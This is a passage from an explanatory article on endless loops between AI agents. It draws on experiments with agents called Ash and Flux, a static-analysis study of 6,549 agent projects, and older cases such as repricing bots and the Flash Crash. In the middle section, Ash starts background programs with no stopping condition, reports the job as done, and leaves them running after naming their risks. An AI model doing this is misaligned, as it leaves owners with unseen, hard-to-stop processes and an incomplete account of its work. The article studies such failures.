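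A conversation like this can continue forever without growing, because each message produces one reply. In the terms used for the booksellers, its multiplier is 1. If three agents in the same chat each reply to every message from the others, each message produces two replies, and the tenth round contains 1,024 times as many messages as the start. Agents that read several messages before sending one reply would avoid this growth.

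### Noticing a loop and stopping it

The other attempts bear on whether a capable agent would notice a loop and leave it. In one, Ash had to keep checking some files for changes. It found none after about three minutes and stopped. In another, the task was set up so that each check caused a further change. Ash handed the work to two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done. When the researcher asked what would happen with more such programs, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and difficulty shutting them down later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

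In another attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange. To an observer, this would have looked like a conversation between two agents, although Flux was writing both sides. Like the faulty repricer that kept undercutting to win a Buy Box it already held, Flux had failed to identify itself correctly.

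When the agents recognized a loop, they only sometimes stopped it. These were single trials with one model available in early 2026, so they cannot show how often either outcome occurs or what current models would do.

An agent that decides to stop may be unable to do so. Elsewhere in the study, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. Each new message restarted it, and it had no way to mute incoming messages. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even an agent with perfect judgment would have failed here.

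### Loops in agents' own code

Incidents like these do not show how common endless loops are. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches an agent's code, without running it, for what they call infinite agentic loops. These are paths that can repeatedly trigger costly actions, such as calls to a language model, without an effective limit. The researchers ran the program on 6,549 agent projects. It flagged 74 possible loops, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

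That is about one project in 139. The figure measures how many projects contain code that could loop without limit, not how often they actually do. It may also be too low, because checking the 74 reports could identify false alarms but not loops the program had missed.

One confirmed loop was in a project called Bisheng. The code calls a language model and, if the output contains a web search request, adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an output without a search request. That usually happens after a few searches, but this part of the code sets no limit.

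Each round of such a loop costs more than the last, because the model rereads the whole conversation on each call. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten rounds and about 5 million over a hundred, which is about 90 times as many.

Most of the causes of loops that Hou and colleagues list can arise within a single agent, such as a program that retries a failed step forever or a tool that calls the agent that called it, and only some involve agents handing work to each other. The method is also more likely to find loops within a single project, because it analyzes one project's code at a time. If two firms' agents answer each other's messages, neither firm's code contains the whole loop. The same inspection would have missed the loop between the two booksellers' programs, since each program set one price and then waited.

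The study also excludes loops in which an agent keeps working without making progress, unless the problem is visible in the code. Its figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents with different owners will trigger each other.

Most popular tools for building agents let developers limit the number of steps an agent can take. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these limits out, set them too high to have any effect, or put them in the wrong place. For example, if an agent may send at most 50 replies per session but a scheduled job opens a new session every 30 minutes, the agent can send 2,400 replies a day without exceeding the limit.

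### Speed, detection and stopping

The table compares the incidents with the 2011 book.

| Case | Speed | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology book | One round a day, probably for about six weeks | A customer | One seller's price dropped and the other's followed |
| Flash Crash | Many trades a second, with prices falling for 13 and a half minutes | The exchange's software | A five-second pause |
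| Wikipedia bots | Some exchanges lasted years | Researchers, who took routine edits for fights | Usually nothing, because there was no conflict to end |
| Ash and Flux, by accident | A person prompted them every few messages | Their owner, who took it for an endless loop | The owner shut Flux down |
| Ash and Flux, on purpose | About 300 messages in an hour or in nine days, at 200 tokens each | The researchers who started it | The agents or their owner, depending on the account |

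In the Flash Crash, people had too little time to understand what was happening, so only an automatic limit could have helped. The booksellers had weeks but little reason to look, because their spiral cost them almost nothing. Two agents that talked to each other also gave their owner little reason to look. At $10 per million tokens, their 60,000 tokens would have cost 60 cents, too little to stand out on a bill. The scheduled jobs and background programs they left on the owner's computer mattered more than the cost.

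People can also see a loop where there is none, as the owner of Ash and Flux did. The owner could have settled the question by asking everyone to stop writing to the agents for a few minutes and seeing whether the agents carried on. On Wikipedia, settling the same question took researchers who knew what each bot was for, because no single edit looked wrong.
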